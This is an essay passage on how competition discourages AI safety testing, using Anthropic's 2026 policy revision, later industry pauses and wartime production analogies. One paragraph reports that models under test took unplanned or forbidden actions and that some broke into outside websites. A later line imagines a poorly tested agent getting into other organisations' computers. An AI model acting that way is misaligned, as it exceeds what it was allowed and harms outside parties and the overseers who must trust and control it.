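Testing is easy to cut because a product released without a test looks much like one that passed it. Suppose two AI developers each have a new model ready, three months of testing would make it safer, and being ahead is worth $500 million a month. A developer that tests alone loses $1.5 billion to the other, but if both test, neither falls behind. Each may prefer that both test and still be unwilling to start before the other does.

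Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a version of this argument when it changed its safety policy in February 2026. It dropped its original commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The revised policy warns that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

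Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published risk reports, outside reviewers and separate commitments that relate to competitors. The change is therefore good evidence that rivalry can weaken a promise to stop, but showing that Anthropic tested its models less would require records of the tests.

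Later that year developers did slow down. From July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reported that models under test had taken unplanned or forbidden actions, and that some had broken into outside websites, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models after such incidents. At the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

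Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular incident. He acknowledged that holding back releases had led to "costly delays", and Anthropic held them back less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Commercial pressure evidently did not prevent every pause. But the delays lasted only weeks, and they came when several leading developers had just had similar trouble, which probably reduced the risk of falling behind. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that such restraint goes far enough, because Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and so encourages others to race.

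A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the penalty for testing. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and he has called for mandatory tests by government agencies or independent organizations. His company, Anthropic, would benefit from seeing its rivals bound by rules it already follows, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. In 1942 a government order made it safe for car firms to stop making civilian cars, which none had wanted to do alone, and an order could do the same for AI testing.

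### Who would set priorities and bear the losses?

When companies compete for customers, nobody ranks their projects by importance, so computing power goes largely to whoever will pay for it. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs were already limiting their use of AI. Allocating computing power by price avoids the inflated priority ratings of 1942, but it also lets an advertising firm outbid a hospital.

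The American government has used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make firms fill defence orders first, and used it in 2020 for medical supplies. It could presumably give priority to orders for chips or power equipment too. Its agreements with AI developers have so far been much weaker. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that President Trump called "morally binding", but the Speaker of the House called it a set of voluntary commitments, according to IBTimes UK.

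A government with fewer limits on its power could go further. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth. Such a state could assign workers and electricity to AI projects by decree, as Britain assigned workers in 1941. But a decree could not produce a good design for a claims department, and officials afraid of missing a target might hide the failures that others need to learn from.

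Most of the losses from a hasty reorganization would fall on people with no say in it. Investors would pay for abandoned systems, but customers would suffer from the errors, staff would lose jobs to tools that might not work, and outside organizations would have to repair the damage when a poorly tested agent got into their computers. Firms could also become less efficient for a time, as Field estimates American factories did after 1941.

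A government that wanted wartime speed could guarantee firms against some of these losses, as the Defense Plant Corporation did. But the corporation knew which plants the armed forces wanted, whereas for most uses of AI, officials would have to pay for reorganizations without knowing what the finished firm should look like. Firms would have reason to choose the most expensive plan, because the government would pay if it failed.
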